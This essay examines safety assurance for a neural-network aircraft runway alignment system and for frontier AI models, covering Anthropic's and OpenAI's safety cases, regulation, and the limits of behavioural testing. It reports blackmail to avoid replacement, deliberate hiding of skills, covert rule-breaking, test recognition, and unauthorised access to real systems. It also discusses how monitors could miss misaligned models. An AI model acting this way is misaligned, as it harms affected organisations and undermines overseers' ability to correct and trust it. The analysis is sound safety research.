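*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes over after touchdown and must keep the aircraft's nose pointing along the centre of the runway while the aircraft slows to a stop. Paul and colleagues suggest that such systems could serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005.

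One camera sits on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, made up of a filter and a neural network. The filter rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, combines the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The design has two versions, only one of which has a person who can override the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic in either version, so Paul and colleagues assume that the system belongs to level A, the strictest of aviation's design assurance levels. Level D is for equipment whose failure has only minor effects.

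The three-camera system has not been built, but the network exists. Other researchers trained it on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moved along a single runway while a simulated camera on its right wing took one picture a second. To keep the network simple enough to examine with Marabou, a successor to the verifier Reluplex, they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, turned each picture grey and reduced it to 8 rows of 16 blocks. The network receives only the 128 brightness values of these blocks.

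The researchers trained one network on 179,327 pictures taken in the morning, in the afternoon, under overcast skies and at night, and four others on pictures from one of these conditions each. The table gives each network's mean squared error (the average squared difference between its estimates and the true values) on pictures that were not used to train it.

| Training pictures | Error in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
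|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions. Its mean squared error is about 3 by day and 15.7 at night, so its typical error grows from about 1.8 to about 4. They do not say how much of this is metres of position and how much is degrees of angle. The difference matters because an aircraft that rolls 100 metres at 4 degrees from its intended direction ends up 7 metres to one side.

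The other rows show what can happen in conditions the developers forgot. If they had collected and tested on only morning pictures, they would have reported an error of 2.3 and had no reason to suspect an error of 103.4 at night. The pictures they did collect cover four conditions, which do not include fog or snow.

### Requirements without a tolerance

Whether an error of 15.7 is acceptable depends on the requirements. The system requirement in the GE report is that each perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line during approach and landing. A software requirement repeats this for the network when it receives a filtered picture. Neither requirement specifies how accurate the angle must be, so an engineer could not use them to accept or reject the network's performance at night. Both omit the aircraft's sideways position, which the flight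 management system also needs. They cover the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, but all the training pictures show it moving along the runway.

These requirements are examples that Paul and colleagues do not present as ready for use, but they show how much work it would take to establish Intent. The argument for that property holds only if the requirements capture everything the stakeholders want and engineers can check them. The training data must also suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples, and nobody may use the network outside those conditions.

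The argument for Correctness concerns how engineers trained and tested the network. They must test it on data the developers have never used, first after training and again once it runs on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Any processing of the pictures must be identical in training, testing and flight, because changing how the software shrinks a picture could invalidate all the earlier results. Here too the report specifies what must be shown and leaves the makers of a real system to supply the evidence. The simulated pictures would be a small part of that evidence. They come from one aircraft type, one runway and a camera on the right wing, so they don't show how well a network would do with the camera on the nose or left wing.

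### A program whose parts have no names

For ordinary software, engineers have a good way to look for functions that nobody asked for. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires them to trace requirements to the code and test the code against them. For more critical software, they also record which code the tests run. Suppose a manufacturer reuses a steering program that still contains a routine for another aircraft's tail wheel. No requirement mentions a tail wheel, so no test runs the routine, and it shows up as a gap in the record. The engineers then have to remove it or show that it cannot run by accident.

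This method does not work for a neural network. In the runway network, every calculation in the first layer uses all 128 brightness values, and each later layer uses all the previous layer's results. A single picture therefore runs practically all the code, so the record has no gaps after the first test, even if the network would badly misjudge the next picture. The network has no separate group of units for wet runways or faded paint that engineers could trace to a requirement or remove. As the FAA points out, the usual methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

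Paul and colleagues therefore ask what could go wrong, instead of asking which parts are unnecessary. They start with the whole aircraft and work down to the network.

| Level | Failure condition | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| All three subsystems together | No correction data | The flight management system cannot tell where the runway is |
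| All three subsystems together | Dangerously misleading correction data | The flight management system works out a wrong path |
| One network | Wrong output because of noise or distortion missing from the training data | The picture is slightly tilted or stretched |
| One network | No output, because the filter has rejected the picture | Somebody has recalibrated the camera |

The argument for Innocuity then has two premises. Let F be the set of all behaviours of the filter and network that could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and let L be the list the safety assessment produces.

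1. Everything in F is also in L.
2. For everything in L, there is a requirement that deals with it, either on the network and its filter or on a component that receives the network's output.

If both premises are true and the system meets the requirements, nothing in F can cause unacceptable harm. The reasoning is valid, but it does not cover a behaviour that is in F and not in L. Paul and colleagues admit that their list is not exhaustive, and add in a footnote that for real-world systems it is hard to prove that anyone has identified all possible failure conditions.

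Completing the list with broad labels only moves the gap from the first premise to the second. "Wrong output because of something missing from the training data" covers fog, snow, skid marks and much that nobody has thought of, but the second premise then needs a requirement that deals with all of these. The report's requirement is that the training data shall exercise all *known* variations that could affect the output, other than deliberate attacks, so it doesn't cover a variation that nobody knows about. (Paul and colleagues say that they did not analyse the quality of this requirement.) None of the report's requirements covers the last row of the table, in which a network produces no output at all.

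### When three networks agree

Paul and colleagues recognise that training cannot prevent every mistake. A network may give a wrong answer to an ordinary picture, and nothing in its own subsystem would reveal the error. The design therefore has three cameras, and the flight management system must report that it cannot determine the aircraft's position when the outputs of all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

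If two networks agree and the third differs, this alarm does not sound, and the flight management system would presumably follow the majority. That works if the majority is right, but if two networks make the same mistake, they outvote the third. If all three make it, the networks still agree, and the aircraft follows the wrong path without warning.

The protection that three networks give depends on how often they fail together. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong answer on one landing in 1,000. If these failures were independent, all three would be wrong together only once in a billion landings. But if a tenth of each network's failures had a cause that affected all three, they would fail together once in 10,000 landings, which is 100,000 times as often.

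Darkness, glare from a wet runway and misleading paint on the tarmac can affect all three cameras at once, whereas a dirty lens affects only one. The report does not require the networks to have different designs or training data, and experience with separately written programs suggests that even those differences might not prevent shared errors. Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes looking for common modes, meaning single causes that defeat several safeguards at once. Paul and colleagues list misleading data from the three subsystems combined as a catastrophic failure, but they do not discuss whether the networks might share an error.

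The requirement for the alarm has other gaps. It does not define "disagree". Three networks will almost never produce exactly the same number, so without a tolerance the alarm could sound on nearly every landing. The report also does not give the length of a cycle. If the system took one picture a second, as the simulated camera did, ten cycles would last ten seconds, and an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres in that time. Somebody or something still has to steer after the alarm. A pilot could take over, but in the version without a pilot the aircraft may go from incorrect steering to no steering, which the hazard table also lists as catastrophic.

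Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example and say there are other ways to catch such errors. It would be better to compare the networks' estimates with a source other than a camera, such as a radio beam along the runway, which does not depend on what the runway looks like. In their design, the flight management system combines the networks' estimates with information from other sensors, but the alarm compares only the networks with one another.

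### A battery monitor that could do little harm

The GE team had first tried the three properties on a much less dangerous system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, describe a backup supply that keeps a flight recorder running for several minutes when the aircraft loses its normal power. One network estimates the battery's remaining charge, and another estimates how far the battery has aged. These estimates would let maintenance crews charge and discharge the battery less often. The safety assessment found only minor failure conditions, so the system belonged to level D.

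The training data came from only four batteries, three for the ageing network and one for the charge network. Daw and Holloway report in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because it could not show that the data were representative.

This is surprising because in the 2023 version of the argument, Innocuity depended on Correctness. The requirements dealt with every failure on the list, so the network was harmless as long as it met them. The team called this "an ad-hoc solution" and had not yet produced the evidence for it. Daw and Holloway do not explain how Innocuity was later established without full Correctness.

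The low stakes may be part of the explanation. If a battery monitor's worst possible output has only minor consequences, engineers can accept any output without knowing why the network produced it. They need to understand how the rest of the aircraft uses the number, which is much easier than understanding the network. The office robot's bumper works on the same principle. A level A runway system lacks this advantage because its worst output can wreck the aircraft. To get a similar result, the designers would have to limit what the network can do, for example with a separate device that blocks any command that would take the aircraft towards the edge of the runway.

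### How far a guarantee should reach

Holloway mentions a school of thought, without naming anyone who belongs to it, that counts something as a failure only if the system departs from what its specification explicitly says. A guarantee would then need to cover only the specification. A good argument for this view is that engineers can tell when they have proved that an estimated angle is never wrong by more than one degree, but not when they have proved that the system does nothing else harmful. It might also overheat the computer, interfere with the radio or distract the pilot, and somebody can always think of another possibility. If one of these harms matters, someone should write a requirement that rules it out. Forgetting to do so is a mistake in validation, not in checking the system against the specification.

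Holloway replies that the aviation industry does not accept such a narrow definition. A system fails if it does not do what people intended, even if they made a mistake in writing that intention down, because passengers are no safer when the fault is in a document. The ACAS Xu networks, for instance, satisfied several sensible written rules and could still steer a drone into a collision. Holloway's definitions also address the complaint that Innocuity has no limit, since an impact is unacceptable only if it compromises the safety assessment. An overheating computer therefore matters only if it could contribute to a failure that endangers the aircraft.

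That answer makes the task finite, but it also means that a claim of Innocuity is only as good as the assessment behind it. Both sides depend on engineers thinking of every harm that matters, whether they write it down as a requirement or as a failure condition. The main practical difference is that Innocuity makes looking for such harms a condition of approval, while a guarantee that covers only the specification leaves the search to another process, which may not take place.

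A third approach begins with the hazards and derives the requirements from them. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence that a component contributes correctly to a validated intent and does not contribute to failure conditions of the aircraft. Paul and colleagues use the word Innocuity, but their method is much the same. The advantage of starting with hazards is that the effects of a failure are far easier to list than the causes. A steering system can only give the right command, a wrong command or no command, but there is no limit to the reasons why a network might give a wrong one. Engineers do not need a complete list of those reasons if they place their safeguards where the commands leave the network and make them independent of it.

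This seems the most promising of the three approaches for neural networks, because nobody has to work out what each part of the network is for. But it still depends on where the engineers draw the boundary. For example, a list of steering failures will not include an alarm that distracts the pilot at a bad moment. The people who want guarantees to stop at the specification are right that the result should be described as a guarantee about the hazards on the list, and its makers should not present it as proof that the network is harmless.

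Daw, Beecher and colleagues report in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* that certifying agencies are concerned that every applicant could submit a different kind of argument, which would be slow to evaluate and lead to inconsistent decisions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) finds the three properties "too abstract" to show compliance on their own, and expects people to refine them for machine learning. Daw and Holloway answer that the properties are abstract on purpose. A checklist works when industry and regulators agree on the objectives, but they do not yet agree on them for new technology, so applicants must also argue that they have chosen the right ones. Daw and Holloway cite 14 case studies as evidence that this is practical, but some, like the battery monitor, mainly revealed what the engineers could not show.

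### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, deals with a similar problem. These hazards arise because the specification was inadequate or because the sensors and software cannot handle some situation. A camera dazzled by low sun is a typical example. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and programming errors. Daw and Holloway match ISO 21448 with Innocuity, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) calls the two very similar.

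They overlap less than this suggests. Cruise's designers had asked for the pull-over manoeuvre that the taxi performed with a woman underneath it. ISO 21448 addresses that kind of hazard, but Innocuity, read literally, covers only what the specification does not require, so the crash would count as a failure of Intent in Holloway's scheme. The forgotten tail-wheel routine clearly falls under Innocuity, but it has more in common with the programming errors that ISO 26262 covers. The categories are harder to separate for neural networks. Daw and Holloway assign inputs beyond the tested range to Innocuity, but a wrong angle on an unfamiliar picture is also a failure to compute the angle, which the specification requires.

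The road standard also treats unknown hazards differently. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The developers must search for hazardous situations they do not yet know about, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. This is more realistic than Paul and colleagues' conclusion that no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact, because it allows for situations that nobody has found. But it requires an estimate of the remaining risk. A large fleet of cars can gather much of the evidence on the road, but testing cannot do the same for a level A system, because its failures must be far rarer. Paul and colleagues list a network's failure probability and how to tell whether a dataset is representative among the open questions.

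The aviation industry is preparing a standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, presented a draft whose first issue covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026) described the standard as still in development. The first issue will not cover a level A system like GE's. The makers of such a system would have to bring the regulator their own argument, and the regulator would have to decide whether their list of failures was long enough.

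## Safety cases for the most capable language models

A language model working as an agent can write software, send messages and change files, so it can fail in far more ways than a steering system, and nobody can list them all. The companies behind the most capable models, often called frontier models, have nevertheless started writing safety cases for them. Some claims in these cases are about what a model cannot do, and people can test those in much the usual way. Others are that a model has no secret aims, which is harder to test because a model with a secret aim might behave perfectly in every test.

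### Unable, prevented or harmless

The developer of a frontier model can argue that the model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model has no harmful aims. The first two arguments can be made without knowing the system's aims. For example, an office robot would be safe through inability if its motor were too weak to hurt anyone, and safe through a safeguard if its bumper cut the motor on contact.

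An argument from inability rests on tests of dangerous skills. Testers must get the model to do its best, because clumsy instructions can make a capable model look harmless. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the skill back, which is encouraging when testers have them. But the argument from inability stops working as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's claims about models that might automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed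 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track what the model does, and closed computing environments called sandboxes. Whatever the model's aims, a developer can test these safeguards by paying people to attack them. But even accurate tests don't show that the safeguards are switched on, so a developer's claim to be protected can still be false. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, and it downgraded the verdict it had published in February on its own safety.

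Once a model is skilled enough to do serious damage and works inside the developer's own systems, the developer's safety case also has to address the model's aims, because by then the model may be writing the monitoring software.

### Anthropic's case of August 2026

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument to find out what would be difficult about writing a real one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is much more elaborate. It is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. One of its three main parts is about whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

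Anthropic's definition of misalignment is unusual in that it applies to a single computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it and if it could plausibly influence the output. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the definition and its consequence, that misaligned computation "need not be observable". The safety case therefore concerns computation that may leave no trace in what the model writes.

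Anthropic then lists eight pathways to catastrophe. They include a model doing deliberately poor work on safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in a government. For harm through these pathways, Anthropic uses a formula:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

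It applies this to three kinds of misalignment: a known kind, an unknown kind that would appear across many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular contexts. It then adds harm through other pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment. Eight claims are meant to show that the total is small.

| Anthropic's claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests they are poor at reasoning without writing down their steps, and at disguising their actions |
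| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far served the model's assigned task, with no sign of a concealed plan |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier models showed none, training seems unlikely to produce it, and the alignment assessment found none |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence |
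| 5. Safeguards are likely to stop known or context-dependent misalignment from causing a catastrophe | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitors would probably catch one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop unknown misalignment that appears across many situations | The same defences, with much less confidence |
| 7. The list of pathways is sufficient | Anthropic looked for others |
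| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would have a motive |

The formula is true by definition, so only the evidence is open to doubt. Anthropic also fills in the formula with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. Readers can't multiply words, so even if they agree with all eight claims, they can't tell whether the total is one in a thousand or one in a million.

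The argument depends most on Claim 1. Claims 2, 3 and 4 all rest on the premise that Anthropic would have seen signs of serious misalignment if there were any, which is true only if its models are bad at hiding them. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

Claim 5 relies on the model having to make repeated attempts. Suppose it needs ten attempts to do serious damage, and a monitor sees 80 per cent of attempts and recognises half of those it sees. The monitor then has a 40 per cent chance of catching each attempt, and a chance of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of missing all ten. But this calculation assumes that the monitor's chance of missing one attempt is independent of whether it missed the others. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the monitor cannot recognise this sort of behaviour at all, the chance that it misses all ten is over 10 per cent.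 The runway system had the same problem, because its three networks might share an error.

Anthropic admits that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also admits that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly in larger models, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its claims, taken at face value, would make the risk from the eight pathways very low, but it rated the risk "low" because of these uncertainties. The previous rating was "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

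Mowshowitz found the report more candid than expected but rejected claim 7. Anthropic listed eight dangers and explained how it had dealt with each, which is weak evidence about any danger not on the list. GE's engineers had the same problem with their list of failure conditions, although they only had to list what could go wrong with one steering command.

### OpenAI's case for carrying on with training

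A safety case usually concerns a finished system, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes one during training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

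The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) outlines safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while employees use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

There is good reason to begin the safety case during training, because an agent that practises on real computing tasks can do damage even if the company never releases it. But a model in training is particularly hard to make a safety case for, because it changes continually, and an argument about its character could be out of date within a day. The sandbox and the monitors change less often, so the case would have to rest mostly on them, much as a chemical plant's safety case is more about its pipes and valves than its product.

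The guidelines list what a safety case should contain, and OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's admission about rigour is sensible, because aviation's reliability targets apply to software with a written specification, which no frontier model has.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic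 risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. It lists certain ways this could happen, including expert-level help with weapons and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the two laws together and uses "systemic" for risks that either law covers.

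Neither law requires a developer to prove that its model is safe, or to wait for a regulator to accept its safety case, as British offshore operators must. Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggested in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. Under California's law, a developer only has to publish its framework and assessments, and it can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework.

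In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such laws nevertheless presume evidence that outsiders cannot obtain. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent testers usually have, which is mostly limited to questioning a model and reading its documentation. They judged that better access could close the gap for Article 55, but that outside testers had neither the tools nor the access needed for SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk.

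This goes somewhat beyond the text of the statutes, neither of which mentions hidden objectives. A company can probably comply by honestly describing what it did and found. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish what satisfies a law from what anyone can verify. Still, a developer that assesses the risk of a model evading control must address whether the model would try, and then it faces the problem they describe.

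### What a pass is worth

Their main argument concerns two models that behave well in every test. One has a hidden objective and conceals it during testing, and the other never had one. The testers end up with the same record for both models, so they cannot tell them apart however closely they study it.

An invented example shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a harmful aim and hides it. A hiding model passes the alignment test 95 per cent of the time, because it usually recognises what the test is for. An honest model passes 99 per cent of the time. The model passes. The chance that it is hiding something is now

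(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.095 / 0.986 = 9.6 per cent.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the model passing the test, even though honest models pass it 99 per cent of the time. If the hiding model also passed 99 per cent of the time, the figure would stay at exactly 10 per cent, which is the case Seth and Sankarapu describe.

More tests of the same sort reduce the suspicion only slowly. Bringing it below 1 per cent would take 59 passes, and an honest model would have a 45 per cent chance of failing at least one of those tests. These figures also assume that the results are independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next one like it. The 3/n rule does not help either, because even a million trials without a failure might show only how the model behaves when it is being tested.

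Using a test that a hiding model is less likely to pass reduces suspicion far more than making the test longer. If a hiding model passed only half the time, a single pass would reduce the suspicion to 5.3 per cent, and if it passed one time in ten, to 1.1 per cent. Anthropic's claim 1, that its models are bad at covert behaviour, is meant to support the view that a hiding model should give itself away fairly often. But most of the evidence for claim 1 comes from tests in which models did badly, and a model with something to hide would have a reason to do badly in them.

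Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate for showing that a model has a certain skill, and often for measuring bias or robustness. Aviation regulators also rely on evidence that falls short of certainty, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation is different because physics limits what an aircraft can do and engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail. They say frontier models have no such limits yet.

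### How well models recognise a test

How close real models come to the 95 per cent in the example depends partly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts and prompts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better when the transcripts showed an agent at work.

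That experiment measured what models can do when asked, not whether this ability changes their behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour by giving models control of a fictional company's email, in a scenario where a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The difference is large, but the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways.

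In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them. Some of the fall may therefore come from the model recognising tests, and the improvement in ordinary use could be smaller.

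These models are all from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at spotting a test. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The example supports this reply, because the 95 per cent is the pass rate of a hiding model, which cannot be inferred from a low rate of awareness among well-behaved models. Counting remarks about tests also misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

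### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from a model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes text. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations h₁, h₂, … hₙ while a model gives honest and deceptive answers, then choose weights so that the score

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. They can then apply the score to new answers, including ones that look perfectly innocent.

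Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If a hiding model in the earlier example passed such a test only 5 per cent of the time, a pass would cut the suspicion from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. No plausible number of ordinary tests in that example reduced it as much.

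But the 95 per cent detection rate was measured on deception that the researchers knew about, some of which they had asked for. It applies to a hidden aim only if that aim looks similar inside the model, and nobody has a confirmed natural example to compare. False alarms are another problem when a developer monitors everyday use. If 100 of a million answers are deceptive, the probe flags at least 95 of them along with about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered their probe promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

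In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This result supports Seth and Sankarapu's case for more access. It supports their case for using activations less clearly, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

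Seth and Sankarapu admit that a probe can give repeatable results without measuring what matters, and that a developer could train a model until the probe gives good readings. They therefore propose that an outside verifier check three things together: the probe, how switching off the relevant parts of the model affects the behaviour, and whether those parts appeared during safety training. The verifier would work in a sealed computing environment and publish the result even if the checks failed. They think probes and small-scale switching-off experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of checks is not yet feasible for models above 400 billion, which probably include the most capable ones.

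### One model held back, one incident found late

Tests are much better at revealing a problem than at excluding one. In the example, a failed test would raise the suspicion of a problem from 10 to 36 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The tests served their purpose in a safety case because the company had a standard and gave up a planned release when the model did not meet it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer that improves a model after a failed test has to show that the model later passes because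 it behaves better, and not merely because it has had more practice at similar tests.

Anthropic was slow to discover that its models had already done things they should not have done. In October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times*.

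Another incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and went undetected for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it and three other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found those three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the January case. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

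For about seven months Anthropic did not know about an incident that bore directly on its safety case. In that time it published both its February *Risk Report* (2026) and a sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The company had not looked in the right place, and nothing suggests that the model concealed the incident. This counts only partly against claim 5, because the claim is about monitoring in ordinary use and these were tests. The incidents also show a less familiar risk of evaluation awareness, which is that a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real may do damage when it wrongly believes they are not. The testing environment's makers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up made that false.

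The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards for the test, so the rate is little evidence of how the released product would behave, though it is some evidence about the model's aims and restraint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had seen such willingness before, and had argued in an April update on an earlier Mythos model that this willingness did not significantly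 raise the risk of serious harm.

### Who looks for the bad news?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, criticised safety cases long before anyone wrote one for a language model. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and interpret unclear evidence as support. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Leveson would rather have engineers analyse hazards from the start of the design, looking for ways the system could do harm.

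Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the danger is real and try to address it within the method. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) requires developers to search for defeaters while they write the case and to record how they resolved each one, so that reviewers can see what they considered. On this view, Nimrod had a bad safety case, and a good one would have contained Leveson's analysis.

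That is a fair answer if the company really does search. Anthropic's report does some of this: it lists its main weaknesses, includes a review of the argument by Claude, and gives a worse rating than the previous one. But Mowshowitz complains that in several places Anthropic concedes an objection and leaves the conclusion unchanged. Even when a developer describes a defeater fairly, the same bias, along with its interest in selling the product, can lead it to decide that the defeater doesn't matter much.

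Outsiders were responsible for much of what went right. Anthropic found the January transcripts while assembling material for METR. Mowshowitz notes that trouble at OpenAI had prompted the original search, and AISI was the first to report the Mythos 5 incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable about the Opus 4.6 case and found most of the evidence clearly presented.

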